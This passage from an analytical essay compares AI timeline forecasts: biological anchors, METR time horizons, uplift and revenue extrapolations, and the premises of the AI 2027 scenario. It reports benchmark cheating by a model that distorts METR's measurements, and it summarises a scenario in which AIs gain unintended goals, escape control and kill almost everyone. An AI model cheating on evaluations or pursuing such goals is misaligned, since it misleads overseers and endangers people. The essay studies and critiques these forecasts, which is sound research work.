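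years after 2025 = log₂(7.5 × 10^33 ÷ 4 × 10^26) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 19

The training run becomes affordable in about 2044.

Because the trends are exponential, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years. But the horizon length can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. The same calculation gives 2035 with the short-horizon median of 10^31. With the long-horizon median of 10^38, spending reaches its ceiling before the requirement is met, so the date is the late 2050s at the earliest, more than twenty years later. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that different intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

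Her full model repeats the calculation with a distribution for each anchor and adds up the results:

chance by a given year = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that the requirement is affordable by then)

This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Which inputs rest on evidence

| Input | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Measured, then extended | Past hardware prices, with a judgement that they level off after falling a millionfold |
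| Algorithmic progress | Measured on a narrow task, then adjusted | Image recognition, where the computation needed had halved every 16 months; Cotra slowed this by judgement |
| Data requirements | Measured on small networks, then extended | Experiments with networks far smaller than a brain |
| Growth in spending | Argued for | Comparison with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project |
| The brain's processing rate | Argued for | Numbers of synapses and how often they fire |
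| Tenfold allowance for human design | Judgement | Loose comparisons between machines and their natural counterparts |
| Horizon length | Judgement | Arguments about learning that point in both directions |
| Weights on the anchors | Judgement | How plausible Cotra found each one |

The step from brain-equivalent computation to transformative AI is also a judgement. Cotra argued that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training methods are much less efficient, so training would have to produce a model with its own, more efficient way of learning. Evolution gave humans this ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so she inferred that judging whether a model has become a better learner might take a similar amount of experience.

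She also gave reasons why much shorter stretches might be enough. Human supervisors can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result, long chains of reasoning consist of short steps, and what a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. No experiment in 2020 could show whether shorter stretches would be enough.

Cotra checked her formula against one case. It implied that a model able to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would cost about $200 million to train, which would explain why nobody had made one. But nobody would have made one either if training couldn't produce such a model at any price, so the check gives the formula little support.

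### Do the anchors bear on the date at all?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that models based on computing power don't establish a date. He held that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available hardware, but they have no graph for the other two.

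His best example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's processing rate by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that rate in 2008, so Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right, but it didn't help him predict when anyone would know how to turn that hardware into intelligence.

Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation required falls over time. Yudkowsky replied that steadily halving this requirement can't represent the invention of a new method. In 2006, he argued, neural networks with many layers hardly worked, and extra computing power would not have fixed them. Yet a steady halving implies that researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times its computing power.

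He also compared computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which a computer can draw 20 watts. This comparison proves less than he wanted, because more training computation has reliably improved neural networks, while drawing more electricity does not in itself improve them.

Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the estimate, which was to bound timelines rather than pinpoint them. Training one enormous network is a crude method, but if it would work, then by the time anyone can afford to do it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. A new method would bring the date forward, so it would not refute a claim about the latest likely date.

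This answers the objection from new methods but not the one about knowledge, because an upper bound exists only if the crude method would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He expected the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought the opposite was probably true, though he granted that this view was tentative. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But they did so with new training methods as well as greater size, so Yudkowsky's prediction about an unchanged design remains untested.

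Karnofsky's defence also supports only a bound on the latest likely date, whereas many readers took the report to give a median. He quotes Cotra as saying that the numbers, taken at face value, should underestimate the probability of transformative AI. She nevertheless treated them as a rough central estimate, because data shortages, testing and regulation could cause delays that the model leaves out. She chose the size of that correction by judgement, so the 2050 figure depended as much on her judgement as on the anchors.

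Neither man thought the anchors were enough to settle on a particular date. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, but he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He added that the report gave people with short timelines no reason to abandon them. Yudkowsky conceded in the imaginary dialogue that he could not call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. He still considered it uninformative, and said he had other reasons for believing in earlier dates.

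### Adding AI that does AI research

In Cotra's model, computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve at rates that don't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, removed this assumption in 2023. In his takeoff model, AI gradually takes over tasks in research and in the wider economy. This increases the effort going into chips and algorithms, which makes more capable AI affordable, and that AI takes over more tasks. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), a retrospective by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

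Davidson's forecast depends mostly on two parameters. The first is the computation needed for AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson based this amount on Cotra's anchors, and it largely sets the date. The second is the gap between that amount and the smaller amount needed for AI that can do a fifth of those tasks. This gap determines how long AI helps with research before it can do every task.

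The worked example above shows why the gap matters. Suppose AI starts to help when the affordable computation is still 10,000 times too small, and doubles the speed of all three trends from then on. The last 10,000-fold increase would take five years instead of ten, so the date would move from 2044 to 2039. If AI became useful only when the shortfall was a hundredfold, the date would be only two and a half years earlier than 2044. People would also get less warning in that case, because the world would go from partial to full automation more quickly.

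How much the help speeds up progress depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks from tasks that still need people. If doubling all the research effort ever spent on algorithms would more than double their efficiency, AI researchers could keep accelerating progress without any new chips. With smaller returns, the acceleration would fade unless the supply of chips also grew. Data on both the returns and the bottlenecks are thin, so later models with the same loop, including the AI Futures Project's, also have to rely partly on judgement.

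Other models replace different parts of Cotra's. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the trends in investment, hardware prices and algorithms, but bases the required computation on experiments with AI instead of neuroscience. It uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training computation and how well an AI model predicts text, to estimate the computation at which an AI model's writing would be indistinguishable from a person's over a long passage. This approach still needs an assumption connecting convincing writing to the ability to do the work described, because an AI model could write a passage that reads like a scientific paper without having done the science.

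Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, combines a computing-power model with a model of economic growth. In GATE, investment in AI depends on its returns, whereas Cotra assumed that spending would follow a fixed path. This makes GATE more useful for studying how automation would affect wages and output than for predicting a date, and its users still have to specify how much computation full automation requires.

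### How the 2020 estimate has fared

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, partly because she now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research, and partly because short horizons seemed more plausible to her. These revisions changed the threshold and the bridge, whereas the largest error that later reviewers found was in one of the trends.

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures for what had happened since 2020, and the estimated date for AGI became 2030. Alexander explains that Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%, a tripling. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks up to ten times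 faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

Correcting this number would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations only if Cotra's limit on the total gain from better algorithms were also corrected. Alexander concludes that the first correction would have been enough. Cotra set the limit at a hundredfold for some anchors and a thousandfold for the genome anchor. In the simplified calculation without a limit, tripling the efficiency of algorithms every year from 2020 moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2032. With a thousandfold limit, progress at that rate would stop in 2026, and the date would be 2043.

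Alexander also says Cotra was nearly right about spending. This seems generous for the years after 2025, when she projected that spending would grow by about 40% a year. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts the growth of training computation at 3.55-fold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.4. That implies spending has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and AGI has not arrived. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback during training. A model trained mostly to predict the next word, with almost immediate feedback, may well complete tasks that last hours. Cotra had listed this carry-over from short-horizon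 training to longer tasks as a reason why short horizons might be enough, so the success of such models is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

Critics had identified the weak input years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the algorithmic forecast, though he mainly objected to the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also pointed out that she had used single values for uncertain trends, which made the final distribution too narrow. Yudkowsky mocked the halving time as an adjustable number that happened to produce a forecast of thirty years. The date of 2030, however, came from new measurements rather than from these criticisms.

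Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, and they want outsiders to test the models as severely as climate or economic models. One rough check uses Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, which estimates that a network of American data centres could support a training run of between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, that run would be equivalent to one of between 10^33 and 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This range contains the medians of both the genome and the medium-horizon anchors.

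If the true requirement is higher, the date depends on how fast training computation and algorithmic efficiency grow once spending no longer can. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that training computation would then grow only 1.4-fold a year, and that repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. If this slowdown begins in 2028, with training runs of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the long-horizon anchor is correct, the necessary training run becomes affordable in about 2037, provided algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year. If efficiency instead grows by the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, the date is about 2049.

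## How are dates drawn from trends in measured performance?

Forecasters who distrust estimates of the brain's processing rate can instead measure AI performance from year to year and extrapolate the trend. They don't have to guess how much computation an ability requires, but they still have to choose a threshold and explain why crossing it matters. Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

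### The time horizon

Scores on an ordinary benchmark cannot exceed 100%, and AI now gets close to that limit so quickly that the scores soon stop showing progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead used the time a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI can do, which has no upper limit.

Researchers assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. Picking out a particular type of file from a list of four takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length.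 They estimated the length of another 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter.

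The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI can run unattended, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

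GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, a date needs only one line of arithmetic:

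months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at 167 hours, a month of work. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so they thought an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a new employee does. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise in the measurements but not changes in the trend or differences between the tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

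Both inputs have since changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The current horizon has risen too. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake and lowered it to 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Starting there:

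4.3 × log₂(167 ÷ 17.4) ≈ 14 months

That puts one-month tasks in June 2027, two years before the original central date. If each doubling takes seven months, the wait is 23 months. Using the withdrawn figure of 14.5 hours would make either estimate only a month or two later.

A month of work is one possible threshold among many. Lifland guessed ten years for a superhuman coder in 2025, and a forecaster could as easily choose one year. The table shows the resulting dates, counting a year as 2,000 working hours:

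| Threshold | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | January 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | September 2028 | December 2029 | March 2032 |

At 4.3 months per doubling, raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the predicted date by two and a half years. With a one-year threshold, switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays it by almost as much. METR can narrow the range of trends by testing more models, but testing can't show which threshold corresponds to the end of human programming.

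The threshold also includes a required reliability. The same early Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so an AI that completes 80% of one-month tasks would arrive in May 2028, eleven months later than one that completes 50%.

### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

METR warns that its task suite can't give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR timed people on five and estimated how long the other 26 take.

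With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) tested several such choices on Opus 4.6. When it left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. When it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this change improved the model's results. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, so that it crosses 50% success at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to correct it.

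Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. Metavert reports that in METR's June 2026 results, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. At 4.3 months per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest equals more than a year and a half of progress. The highest figure is already past the one-month threshold.

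That same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. As the time horizon becomes harder to measure, assessments rely more on judgements like this.

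The trend can be reliable even when the horizons are uncertain. If METR had overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would distort the slope, but this has not been tested.

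The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For the period since 2023, METR's new suite gave a doubling time a fifth shorter than the old suite did, mainly because it lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were scarcely harder than tasks of two minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth around 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come from models crossing an easy part of the scale. That can't explain the later growth from about two hours for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in ten months, a doubling time of roughly four months on the harder part of the scale.

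*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but human timings for them cost the most to collect.

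### Which curve, and for how long?

So far, people who extended the long-run trend have tended to forecast too little progress. In January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

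Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions against later results, added another observation and repeated the test. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. Prediction error is a better test than fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

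Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines fit each of these best, with the horizon plotted on a logarithmic scale. One line was for older models and the other for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, which allows an AI five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools.

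Several curves that keep steepening predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The data don't clearly rule out either steady growth at the new pace or superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a forecaster can assume either.

The choice then depends on what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, puts current growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over only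 while that spending is small. However, AI that helps with AI research could keep the pace up or raise it. The past horizons don't show the effect of either the spending limit or AI's help with research.

### Are the tasks like real work?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software scores most of the results. A real engineer has to find out what colleagues want, share computers with them, and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

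If AI does worse on real work than on the benchmark by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later by a fixed amount. One METR experiment gives an idea of how large this delay could be. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make a few repairs to METR's own software, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR's human timings also come from people new to the project, so a forecast of when AI could replace maintainers needs a threshold 5 to 18 times higher. This adds 10 to 18 months at the current pace.

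The error in the date is larger if the gap is widening, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is. Using OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI, he calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

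A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of nearly two years. But the METR horizons in his comparison are converted from Epoch AI's general index, not measured by METR on those models, so the ratio includes any error in the conversion. His evidence undermines equating the one-month threshold with a month of a company's research, but it doesn't establish a slower trend, partly because it covers only four months at one company.

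Other tests on real work support the first of these conclusions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding what is worth testing is close to the core of research, so this weakness matters more for predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive than for predicting when an Automated Coder will, since the latter needs to replace only the engineers.

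### Extending uplift and revenue

Forecasters can't infer a company's need for programmers from a time horizon without assuming a threshold, and that threshold is disputed. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two quantities that they considered closer to the milestone.

Their preferred quantity is coding uplift, and with Kokotajlo's inputs it puts an Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. That estimate depends heavily on his doubling time of five months. The surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months and move the date to November 2027.

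Taken at face value, the rise in surveyed uplift from 1.25 to 4 implied even faster growth, with uplift minus 1 doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Subtracting 1 also makes the growth rate very sensitive to the first survey. A true starting uplift of 1.5 instead of 1.25 would have given a doubling time of 2.7 months, and 1.1 would have given 1.4 months.

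In the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to AI capability, then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, or about a year's progress, but they expect a slowdown and assume it will grow five- to sevenfold a year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company earns $50 billion a year, its revenue grows sixfold annually, and Automated Coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year. Revenue must then grow 20-fold, which takes about 20 months. If Automated Coder instead corresponded to $3 trillion, the growth would take about 27 months.

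The advantage of using revenue is that companies count it more carefully than anyone can estimate uplift. But revenue is much less closely linked to coding than uplift is, because it also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company reserves for customers. A company that had an Automated Coder might prefer to use those chips for its own research.

### How well do people know their own uplift?

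The uplift method depends on knowing how much AI helps now. The simplest way to find out is to ask programmers, but METR has tested this more directly by timing them. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarises the first result, that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. The same developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, which would put the uplift above 1 when the measured value was below 1.

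METR's next trial, reported in February 2026, gave the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, since the people who would show the largest effect are the most likely to refuse.

The average of 4 in Anthropic's April 2026 survey is far above the result of either trial. The surveys and trials covered different people, models and work, so both could be accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose private estimate Kokotajlo also used, put the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7. Outsiders have little chance to check the companies' figures, and even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence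 redacted.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but reply that this bias inflates the growth rate only if the bias has been growing too. That is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, though enthusiasm for a new model could easily grow along with its abilities. Even a constant bias would inflate the estimate of current uplift.

A newer design doesn't rely on self-reports or require people willing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

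The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, but it is evidence about the doubling time. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. If Opus 4.6 gave any uplift, a 1.8-fold increase over those four months means that uplift minus 1 was doubling in less than five months. The pilot covered a single task, of a kind that suits AI unusually well, so it offers modest support for Kokotajlo's figure.

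### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and all three gave similar dates for Automated Coder. He found the agreement striking and became somewhat more confident in his forecast. He wrote that he had not worked out the answers before choosing the inputs, and the group said its members had tried not to look at results while choosing theirs. Lifland, however, had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

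One reason to discount the agreement is that the three methods share most of their steps. Each estimates how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) an Automated Coder requires, and the same model then projects when a company will have that much. If the growth of computing power slows, all three dates move later.

Each forecaster also chooses the inputs to all three methods. Someone who expects Automated Coder in about two years will tend to find a nearby horizon, a short doubling time and a modest revenue threshold plausible, even without doing any arithmetic. The three forecasters' results suggest that this matters. Using the same methods, Kokotajlo reached an overall median of November 2027, Halstead of January 2029 and Lifland of January 2030. Some of that spread comes from adjustments they made afterwards, but the date evidently varied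 more between forecasters than between Kokotajlo's three methods.

The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's views about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, which he could not have known before doing the calculations. A better test would have three people each set the inputs for a different method without knowing the others' choices.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the time horizon paper, responded to the AI Futures Project's model by building a smaller one. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa argued that a complex model can be more accurate but is also harder to understand and easier to overfit. He particularly objected to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether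 the time horizon grows superexponentially and could by itself move the predicted date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

It projects f, the share of AI research that AI can do. People do the rest at their old pace, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), or 100-fold when AI does 99%. The share grows with effective compute:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (effective compute ÷ E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation increases with capability. AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, but the search gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

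This formula is enough for a rough forecast. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work at the start of 2026. He also assumed that each year algorithms were becoming five times as efficient and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If f starts at 37.5% and v is 0.35, both near the middle of his ranges, AI needs about two million times as much effective compute to do 99% of the work. At a constant 13-fold a year, it would reach that point in autumn 2031. The full model, which also slows the growth of computing power after 2029, gives a median of 2032.

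The same rough calculation reaches 95% automation, a 20-fold speed-up, in late 2029, so Kwa's date and Kokotajlo's differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Varying only v across Kwa's range moves the date for 99% automation from the end of 2028 to 2034.

Kwa made several assumptions that make his predicted date later, including that AI never automates all research and never develops better research judgement than people. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His results show that an early date doesn't depend on superexponential horizons or on most of the original model's 33 parameters.

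They are weaker evidence about the inputs that the two models share. Kwa called his values educated guesses. He took them from other timeline models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He wanted to test the model against the years before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that a test would have almost nothing to measure.

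## Do scenarios argue for their assumptions or only for their timing?

Kwa's model predicts when AI research will be automated, but not what companies, governments and the AIs themselves will do next. A scenario writer has to decide all of that, so a scenario needs more premises than a model does. Readers can easily miss these premises because in a story they look like events.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

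In August 2021, before AI 2027, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting models that reason in written steps, heavier use of computing power while a model answers, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors: the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2022, not 2025, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. This record is a good reason to read Kokotajlo's next scenario, but people remember the post because it did well. The post also ends before AI automates AI research, and AI 2027 makes its boldest claims about that period.

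AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. Its authors then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and they later added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

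The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company focused on AI that can speed up AI research. China centralises its own AI projects in mid-2026 and steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027. In October a newspaper reports that its newest model is out of control, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides to keep racing, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to AI whose reasoning people can read, and it keeps control of that AI. A few executives and officials end up with enormous power.

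Five supplements accompany *AI 2027*, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, says they turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". But the research did not always come before the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they imported the computing forecast directly into the scenario and used early drafts of the goals supplement to decide what its AIs want, while the timelines and takeoff models served mostly as sanity checks. They told one reader that they had formed their views on timelines, and written most of the text, before METR published its time-horizon graph.

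Some defenders think this is how it should be. They see the timelines model as showing that the forecasters' worldview is compatible with known trends, not as the source of that worldview. This is a fair defence of the forecasters, but a sanity check supports a scenario only if the scenario could have failed it.

### Six premises

The story needs at least these six premises, which the authors support in very different ways:

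| Premise | Support | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods lead to a superhuman coder | Argued from trends; that the trends continue is taken as given | Timelines supplement |
| AI that can code will soon do research | Argued, with guessed probabilities | Takeoff supplement, on the step from coder to researcher |
| Automation makes research many times faster | Argued for the early steps; close to bare numbers for the later ones | Takeoff supplement, on each milestone's speed-up |
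| Physical and organisational limits don't bind | Argued for research; argued by analogy for factories | Takeoff supplement's replies to objections; Alexander's post |
| The United States and China race | Told as events; only the theft of models has its own supplement | The story from mid-2026; security supplement |
| AIs acquire goals nobody intended | Argued as a range of possibilities | Goals supplement |

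Even the first premise includes more than today's methods. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models start to think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that carry more information than words. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that training such models efficiently would take an algorithmic breakthrough. The story therefore assumes that present trends continue and that this breakthrough happens by March 2027.

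*Review: AI 2027*, published in the magazine Inference, agrees that superhuman coders are coming but says they could arrive any time between 2027 and 2035. It objects that the timelines supplement takes the shape of its curve from older tests, on which models improved by learning more about the world in general. Recent progress in coding comes instead from practice on particular kinds of problem, and those gains may not carry over to other work as easily.

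### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, ask how long people would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher, with no help from AI and no extra computing power. They consider four cases:

| What is missing | Probability | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New practice tasks | 25% | 2 years |
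| New practice tasks that take much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

This is a real argument, although the probabilities are guesses. Its main support is that most barriers that could keep AI from doing research in 2027 would also have kept it from becoming a superhuman coder, and the supplement assumes that the superhuman coder already exists. That works for a general barrier, such as a shortage of computing power. It works less well for a barrier the authors themselves describe. A computer can test whether a program runs, but nobody can quickly test whether a research idea is good.

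The evidence since then is mixed. Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. But when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

### How much faster?

A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast as people do, but experiments still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guess at five separate effects on the speed of research:

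| Effect of having superhuman coders | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Putting all computing power behind the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
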